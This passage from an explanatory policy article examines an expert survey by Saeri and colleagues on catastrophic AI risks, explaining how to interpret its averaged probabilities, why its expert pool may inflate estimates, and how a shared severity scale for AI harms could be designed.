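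The study also asked experts who should deal with these risks. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose models. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many organisations share a responsibility, none of them may accept it. A shared list of risks would therefore still need to name who is responsible for each one.

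### How far to trust the percentages

The 12.8 per cent is for the top category, which ranges from just over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses to human extinction, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction alone. An expert could assign points to this category while thinking only of an expensive accident. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold of 800 million deaths and produced estimates for 2030 of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Different people took part in those tournaments, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference, but it clearly matters a lot.

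All the study's percentages are averages of personal judgements, so a few very worried experts can raise them. If nine experts give a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and a tenth gives 90 per cent, the average is 10.8 per cent, although nine of the ten are far below it. In the study itself, the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. The 95 per cent confidence interval for false information, 8.9 to 18.1 per cent, shows how precisely the researchers know the average, not how accurate the experts are.

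The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates. They specialised in AI risk and had no proven record of forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best forecasters do. Some volunteered through a public form, and these volunteers may have been unusually concerned. About 79 per cent of the experts came from North America or Europe.

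Readers also can't add the risks together. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup> ≈ 85 per cent

The risks overlap, so a single cyberattack might count as a dangerous capability, a use of weapons and a result of competition between developers. The study didn't estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

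The mitigation results are hard to translate into policy because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of mitigation brief. One expert may have imagined strict testing laws and another a few voluntary standards. The study is therefore decent evidence that many specialists think ordinary-looking risks could become catastrophic, but a poor basis for judging exactly how likely that is or which rule would prevent it.

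### Would one severity scale help?

Saeri and colleagues put discrimination, unemployment and weapons on the same scale, much as critics of separation would like governments to do. They suggest a further Delphi study to agree on a better scale. A shared scale would stop "catastrophic" from meaning more than 1,000 deaths in one document and hundreds of millions of people affected in another. Regulators could also report harm in the same terms, making it easier to notice when a harm grows from one level to the next.

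The experts' scale has some of the same faults as the risk tables discussed earlier. The top level has no upper limit, and different kinds of harm at the same level aren't always similarly severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths, even though they put it with more than a million. Widespread misinformation campaigns are at level 2, alongside non-fatal injuries. The researchers raised the threshold for catastrophe to $100 billion because some AI risks already cause over $10 billion of damage a year, but they didn't extend the level below, so a $50 billion loss has no level.

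Two risks can have the same average severity but different chances of catastrophe. Suppose one risk is certain to reach level 4, while another has a 75 per cent chance of reaching level 5 and a 25 per cent chance of staying at level 1. Both average 4, but only the second could end in extinction. The study included a less extreme case. Competition between developers and the danger of weapons and cyberattacks had the same average severity, but the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a higher chance of catastrophe.

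Governments could fix some of these faults by dividing the top level into nested categories, like those Taggart and Wilke suggest for weather warnings. A separate question about whether a harm is permanent would cover a lasting dictatorship. Chin's list of characteristics could be used alongside the scale to show whether a harm comes from one model or from thousands of systems interacting.

New legal duties are needed to make developers report a loss of control during testing and to give someone the job of adding up small harms from different companies, because even a much better scale would do neither. A shared scale would be most useful for recording and comparing harms, with separate methods for deciding what to do about the most extreme ones. If officials used average scores to divide a safety budget, they could again give a common nuisance priority over a small chance of extinction.
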